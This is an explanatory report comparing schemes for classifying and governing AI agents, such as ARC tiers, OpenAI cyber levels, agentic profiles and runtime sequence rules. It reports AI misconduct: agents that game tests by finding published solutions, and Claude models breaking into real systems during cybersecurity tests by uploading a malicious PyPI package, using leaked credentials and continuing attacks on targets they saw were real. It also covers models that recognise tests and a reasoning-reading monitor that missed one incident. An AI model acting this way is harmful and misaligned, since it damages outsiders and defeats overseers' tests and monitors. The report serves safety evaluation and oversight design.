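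Scores can also be too high. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved a task by getting information the test was not meant to provide, such as a published solution. NIST checked its reported cases by hand but warns that its search could have missed others. New tasks, such as those in OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench, help with this problem. So does reading what the agent did instead of recording only whether it succeeded.

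### Scaffolds added after release

A developer may test a model thoroughly and still miss what it can do in a scaffold that somebody builds six months later. The scaffold can change results so much that a rating for the model does not automatically cover every agent that uses it.

Developers can reduce this risk by testing with stronger scaffolds and larger budgets than most users have, and by setting thresholds low enough to allow for later improvements. Deployers can run their own conduct tests on the finished agent, with its real prompt and tools, and repeat them after any change that calls for reclassification.

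Monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss. While Astra is in use, OpenAI runs classifiers that check its reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If they flag a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the software may pause and ask the user to review it, while a flagged task running through the API stops. Monitoring covers real tasks and real scaffolds, but it catches an action only after the agent has begun it, and it raises false alarms on legitimate work.

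### When the test itself causes harm

Faulty test environments can damage outsiders as well as distort results. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic identified Irregular, which later tested GPT-6 Astra, as the partner behind the first three environments. Irregular also built the fourth.

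In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its targets were real, but when researchers reran that transcript from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

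In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it judged the models more harshly, concluding that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that received individual tool results without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but mostly kept going unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

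These reruns are better evidence than the models' own explanations because the researchers changed one thing and watched the effect. The reruns still cannot establish exactly what a model believed. Anthropic's analysis of internal activations only weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Testers can check from outside that a sandbox has no route to the internet, instead of trusting that it was configured as intended. They can also state which systems are in scope, which none of the four prompts did, and give the agent a way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without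 safeguards.

Isolation would not have covered every case. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK institute, in which testers had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A second layer of protection therefore has to monitor the agent's actions. In retrospective tests, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. One set of monitors that read the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they classified the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. A monitor that checks network traffic would not have this weakness.

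The incidents are also a case of changed conditions. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It has now added such a test, and in a simulated version Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

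Finding out how often something has gone wrong is also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. The wider search is much stronger evidence than the first, though it would miss any incident that either stage failed to recognise.

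### Models that recognise a test

A conduct test is useful only if a system behaves roughly the same during the test as elsewhere. Some models can detect when a situation looks like a test and may behave better there than in ordinary use, so a clean record may not reflect their usual conduct.

Anthropic's incidents show that the opposite error can also occur. The models treated a real environment as a test and did things that might have been harmless in a simulation. This makes the follow-up results hard to interpret. In the replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that it was simulated. They might act more carefully on real systems, or they might reach the same convenient conclusion there, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about how far the 30% figure applies outside the test.

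More realistic tests, especially ones built from records of actual work, help keep a model from noticing that it is being tested. Researchers can also run the same task with stronger and weaker signs that it is real and measure how much the behaviour changes. If it changes a lot, the original score is a poor basis for a lower tier. Observing the agent in use is another check, because an agent that behaves well only in tests should have a worse record elsewhere. None of these methods can rule out that a model has noticed the difference between tests and real use, so access limits should not depend entirely on a good test record.

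### How much evidence developers publish

A regulator or customer can use behaviour-based tiers only if somebody has tested the system and released the results. For most deployed agents, that evidence is not public. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents for their AI Agent Index and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no public information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety document specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

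The index covers 2025, and companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Many of the agents use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish test results for those models. These results help in judging capability, but they do not cover the prompt, tools and approval steps that the agent's developer added.

OpenAI now favours going further for its most advanced systems. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for these to be safety cases, the kind of evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use. The proposal concerns frontier training, so it would not help a hospital choose between two scheduling agents that have no published test results.

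## Do the schemes put the same system in the same tier?

The schemes often put the same system in different tiers. A read-only assistant that runs on one of the strongest models is in the middle tier under ARC but at the top level of OpenAI's cyber scale. A coding agent with a weak model and access to live software is in ARC's top tier but below every level of OpenAI's scale. ARC mostly scores what an agent is allowed to access and change, while OpenAI's scale measures what a model could do. An organisation that uses only one will therefore miss risks that the other would identify.

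### Agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each agent four scores instead of a single tier. They compared seven definitions of an agent, starting with Russell and Norvig's, and chose to score autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. The table summarises three of the scales.

| Score | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
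|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Automates one task | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Automates several tasks while a person stays ready to take over | One goal that needs a longer sequence of actions | A group of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs a person's input on critical decisions | Subgoals, pursued directly | Several different kinds of task |
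| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals that it must balance and put in order | Most kinds of human cognitive task |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every kind of human cognitive task |

Efficacy (E) depends on how much the agent can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent acts directly on material objects.

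| Agent's control | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| None (only observes) | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Outside the bottom row, each step up or to the right adds one point. An agent that can rewrite every part of a video game therefore has the same efficacy, E.3, as a robot arm that can only move one kind of box. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scores heuristics, accept that the weights may need adjusting, and suggest that speed, scale or reversibility could be added.

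They then profile four systems: the Go-playing program AlphaGo, two language models and a self-driving car.

| Scale | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

These systems have no single order from least to most agentic. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but less generality, and the Waymo car can do fewer kinds of tasks than Claude but has more direct effects. Claude scores one point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three scales. Its tools explain part of the difference, but it is also a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding tools.

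Each score is meant to guide a different safeguard. An A.1 agent may need only periodic review, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Testers can check a simple goal by comparing outputs with instructions, but complex goals call for more advanced methods. No rule turns the four scores into a tier, so two regulators could agree on a system's scores and still impose different duties.

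The autonomy scale also blurs Zheng and colleagues' distinction between capability and permission, because its levels describe what a system "can" do alone. Lassiter and Bent count it among the many autonomy measures that rely on capability benchmarks. If a highly capable agent must ask for approval before every action, one assessor might give it a 5 for its ability and another a 2 for how people use it.

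*Nature* published a new version in August 2026. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, lists the same four dimensions. 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese press summary, reports that the environment types and example systems are also the same. The definition of an agent now covers systems that act in "one or more" domains. The 2025 version required "multiple domains", which excluded AlphaGo.

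The main additions concern governance. In one example, an agent controlling a power grid misreads a voltage change and reroutes power several times before its supervisors understand the first alarm. Agents like this need hard-coded stopping conditions and an emergency shutdown, and somebody has to check that the supervisors have enough time, information and authority to intervene. For agents with complex goals, the article proposes giving each action a unique identifier so that auditors can trace what happened. As 凤凰网 notes, the framework still lacks working measurements for the scores, and it is unclear who should set the levels.

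### Payments and live software have no column

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The first adviser's environment is mediated, because a client decides whether to trade. The second's is harder to place. It is not simulated, because the money is real, and it is not mediated, because the agent makes the trades itself. It is not physical either, because the definition requires tangible objects.

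The same problem arises with an agent that changes live software. If its control is intermediate, it scores E.2, E.3 or E.4 depending on which column the assessor chooses. The paper's profile of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gives it E.3 for acting "primarily" in a mediated environment, but adds that it can affect the world more directly through calls to other software. The later version apparently keeps the three columns, although the press summary also mentions agents that can make payments.

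A fourth column for direct action on real digital systems would fix this. Its scores should probably match those in the physical column, because a wrong payment or a deleted customer database can be as hard to reverse as a dented car. Assessors could also drop the column names and ask whether the operator can reset the environment and whether a person has to act before the agent's output has any effect. These questions would distinguish a test copy of a website from the live one, even though both are software.

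### Four systems under five schemes

The comparison uses four hypothetical systems, with these assumptions:

- The shutdown controller reads the pressure in one chemical reactor and closes the feed valve if it passes a fixed limit. It has no memory, and it acts in under a second without approval. If it fails, toxic gas could reach people outside the plant.
- The read-only assistant answers employees' questions about internal documents, which are confidential but contain no regulated data. Fixed software finds the relevant passages and passes them to a frontier model. The assistant remembers the conversation until the session ends and has no other tools.
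- The strong coding agent uses the same frontier model in a loop with tools. It can run commands and change a live service that the public uses. An engineer watches, approves major changes and can restore earlier versions of the software.
- The weak coding agent has the same prompt, tools, access and approvals, but a much weaker model. It can usually fix a bug that somebody describes, but it can't plan and finish an open-ended project.

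The comparison uses OpenAI's cyber levels for the capability threshold. OpenAI defines High as the ability to develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The comparison assumes that the frontier model meets the stricter Critical definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and that the weak model falls below High. OpenAI's revision of its framework may change these definitions.

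The comparison also assumes that the organisation applies every scheme to all four systems, although some were not written for simple controllers. In the table, levels with a dot, such as A.3, come from the agentic profiles, and A3 without a dot is one of Zheng and colleagues' permission levels.

| Scheme | Shutdown controller | Read-only assistant | Strong coding agent | Weak coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
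| Textbook type | Simple reflex | Model-based reflex, loosely; also goal-based if its replies work through outcomes | Model-based reflex; also goal-based if predicted results determine its actions | Same as the strong coding agent |
| ARC tier | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability level | C1 | C2 | C4 | C3 |
| Allowed level | A1 at most, which does not fit | A2 | A3 | A3 |
| Agentic profile | A.1, E.3, GC.1, G.1 | A.2, E.2, GC.4, G.4 | A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.4 | A.3, E.3, GC.3, G.3 |
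| OpenAI cyber level | None | Critical | Critical | None |

Several entries required judgement. In ARC, the controller scores 3 for autonomy because nobody can intervene in time, and 3 for blast radius because a failure could harm the public. Both coding agents also score 3 for blast radius. The assistant's highest scores are 2s, for session memory and confidential data. These scores match the typical knowledge assistant Liu and colleagues describe.

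The assistant is C2 because Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system, and this system can only answer questions. A reviewer who rated the model alone would give the assistant C4, the same as the strong coding agent. The matrix has no suitable column for the coding agents, so their efficacy scores are E.3 by analogy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The controller's autonomy score is also debatable. The controller automates one task, which fits A.1, but it does everything it was built to do without oversight, which fits A.5. The paper describes A.1 agents as having predictable, tightly limited actions, so A.1 seems closer to the intended score.

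### Which systems each scheme groups together

Four systems make six pairs. The next table shows how each scheme treats them.

| Scheme | Pairs in the same class | Pairs in different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook type | The two coding agents; possibly the assistant with either of them | The controller and each of the others |
| ARC tier | The controller with either coding agent; the two coding agents | The assistant and each of the others |
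| Capability level | None | All six |
| Allowed level | The two coding agents | The other five |
| Agentic profile | None | All six |
| OpenAI cyber level | The assistant and the strong coding agent; the controller and the weak coding agent | The other four |

Putting two systems in the same class is a mistake only if they need different oversight. The two coding agents need the same backups and approvals because both can break the live service. But they need different containment, because the strong model might find and use an unknown flaw in a sandbox that holds the weak one. A company that relied on ARC would keep the old sandbox when it replaced the weak model with the strong one, because the tier would still be 3.

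ARC also groups the coding agents with the shutdown controller. Its recommended controls for tier 2 include a kill switch, and a company would presumably want one in tier 3 as well. Stopping a coding agent usually prevents further damage, but switching off the controller removes the reactor's protection. Both systems deserve strict oversight, but the controller needs different controls. It should fail in a safe state, with the valve closed, and engineers should restrict who can disable it.

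The cyber level causes a different problem by putting the assistant in the same tier as the strong coding agent. OpenAI describes the Critical rating as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", and the assistant has neither. Both systems still need protection against theft of the model's weights, because a thief could add the tools. But a company that used the rating to choose controls for the finished product might make employees get approval for every question they ask the assistant. It might also give the weak coding agent no special controls, even though a bad command from a weak model can also delete a database.

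The textbook types have the same weakness if they group the assistant with the coding agents. All three keep a record of earlier steps, but only the coding agents can change anything. Oversight strict enough for the coding agents would waste effort on the assistant.

Zheng and colleagues' framework separates most of the pairs, but it also produces the most serious error on any single system. Its examples of C1 include isolated manufacturing systems, so the controller belongs in C1 and gets the same A1 cap that would stop a spam filter from running unattended. An operator might take minutes to notice rising pressure that the controller would detect in less than a second. To approve this ordinary safety device, reviewers would have to ignore the cap and let the device run at A4 or A5.

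Small changes to the assumptions can also change these groups. If the assistant could search medical records, its data score in ARC would rise to 3, and all four systems would be in tier 3. If the coding agents could change only an internal test site with no sensitive data or outside connections, they could fall to tier 2, the same tier as the original assistant.

### Combining the bases

A simple way to combine two schemes is to take the stricter result. For example, an organisation could score Critical as 3, High as 2 and anything lower as 1, then use the stricter of this score and the ARC tier.

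| System | ARC tier | Cyber score | Higher of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown controller | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Read-only assistant | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Strong coding agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak coding agent | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Taking the higher of the two numbers puts all four systems in the same tier, so the combined scheme distinguishes fewer systems than either scheme does alone. Averaging the numbers separates some of the systems, but it ranks the read-only assistant above a controller whose failure could poison people. The organisation can't tell from either result which safeguard is missing.

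*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* proposes assigning levels on a single basis, "architectural capability", which is the range of actions an agent's design allows it to take on its own coordination structure. An agent may be able to execute code and rewrite its own configuration while its permissions and observed behaviour match those of a much simpler system. The paper compares this to an employee who has full administrator access but performs only a few routine tasks. It argues that the design should set the level, because nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will keep the agent below what its design allows.

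That is a good argument for distrusting limits the agent could change, but a weaker one for distrusting limits outside its reach, such as a read-only database account. An assessor could therefore count the actions that remain possible after an independent system has enforced its limits.

It is more useful to keep the results separate and base each safeguard on the result it addresses. The cyber level would determine how strongly to isolate the model and who may use it. The agent's access would determine which approvals and backups it needs. Its design would determine how to test it, because engineers can check the controller's rule at every relevant pressure but can only sample the coding agents' behaviour. Tests of the agent's conduct and records of its use would then help people decide whether they could supervise it less closely.

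Under this approach, the coding agents would need the same approvals for changes to the live service, but the strong one would run in a stricter sandbox. The assistant would have the protections its model requires, without approvals for actions it can't take. The organisation would still need to consider the model's abilities and the system's access together, since a model that can find unknown flaws is more dangerous on a network that leads to the live service.

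OpenAI already varies its safeguards by stage. It contains models in sandboxes during research, tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when outside customers use them. This combined scheme covers one company's models. A customer that connects one to its own payment system has to work out the controls for that connection itself.

### Rules on sequences of actions

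Any tier describes an agent as a whole, but some harms depend on the order of its actions. Suppose the strong coding agent may read customer records and send files to an outside contractor. Each permission is reasonable, but reading the records and then sending them to the contractor could be a data breach. A tier could require approval for every file or ban one of the actions. A rule about the order of actions could instead block transfers only after the agent has read customer records.

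Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a formal account of such rules. Before each action, software outside the agent calculates

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's registered identity and details, P is the list of steps it has taken, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared across the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of action. A system prompt is not a case at all, because it makes some actions less likely but can't stop them.

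The shared record matters when each agent follows its own rules but their combined actions break a rule. In a bank, an advisory agent might read about a confidential merger and then delegate a task to a trading agent. The software could detect the problem from the shared record, though not from the trading agent's own history, and stop the exchange.

If several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results:

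v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Suppose the organisation grades data from 0 to 4 and the agent has read a file at level 3. The example rule against data leaks then scores an email to an outside address at 3/4, or 0.75. If another rule scores it at 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The software lets the action through, pauses for advice or human approval, or ends the task, depending on thresholds the organisation chooses.

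The formula gives the chance of breaking at least one rule only if the rules are independent. If two rules each give 0.5 for the same danger, the total is 0.75, although there is only one danger. Many small scores can also combine into a large one. Twenty rules that each give 0.05 produce a total of 0.64, which could block an action that scores low on every rule. Kaptein and colleagues recognise the second problem and advise organisations to log the results of new rules before enforcing them.

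Their measure of overall risk has a more basic flaw, which is that it uses only the score at each task's final step. Under the leak rule above, an agent could email confidential data, then finish by saving a local file, and the final score would be 0. The highest score at any step would be a better measure.

Some of the example rules are also too loose. One lets a high-risk agent take outside actions once any human approval appears in its history, so approval for a harmless email could cover a later payment. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a stricter version, in which an irreversible action on an object requires earlier approval for that same object. Under this version, approval for the coding agents to change the search page would not cover a change to the payment page. Enforcing this rule requires complete and trustworthy records of which object each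 approval concerned.

Other rules require a follow-up action. For example, an agent that opens a temporary connection to a database should close it when it finishes. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out that one existing system can require an earlier condition but not a follow-up action, because it only permits or denies each call. Denying calls can't make an agent close the connection if the agent has stopped, so something else has to close it or alert a person.

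An action can also follow the rules without being sensible. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes agents that break no policy and use their tools in the required order, but edit code before establishing that the change is needed. The system it proposes therefore checks whether the agent has gathered the observations that would justify the repair.

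Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. They describe a product from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. The product's scores currently indicate severity and are not calibrated probabilities. Agents call its rule-checking software before each step. Kaptein and colleagues warn that compliance is voluntary if an agent can skip this call, so the guarantee depends on whether the surrounding framework makes the call unavoidable. *VIGIL* (2026) does test a similar monitor on real agent runs, using a logic solver to decide whether each action is allowed.

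Agents that write code are the hardest case. One script could read the customer records and upload them, and the monitor might treat the whole script as a single step. A sandbox that reports each file access and network connection separately would make the sequence visible again. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that current agents don't plan ways around the rules, which is risky for the strong coding agent because its model is good at finding routes nobody anticipated. The same sequence rules could apply to both coding agents, but the strong one would need a much harder test of whether it can get around them.
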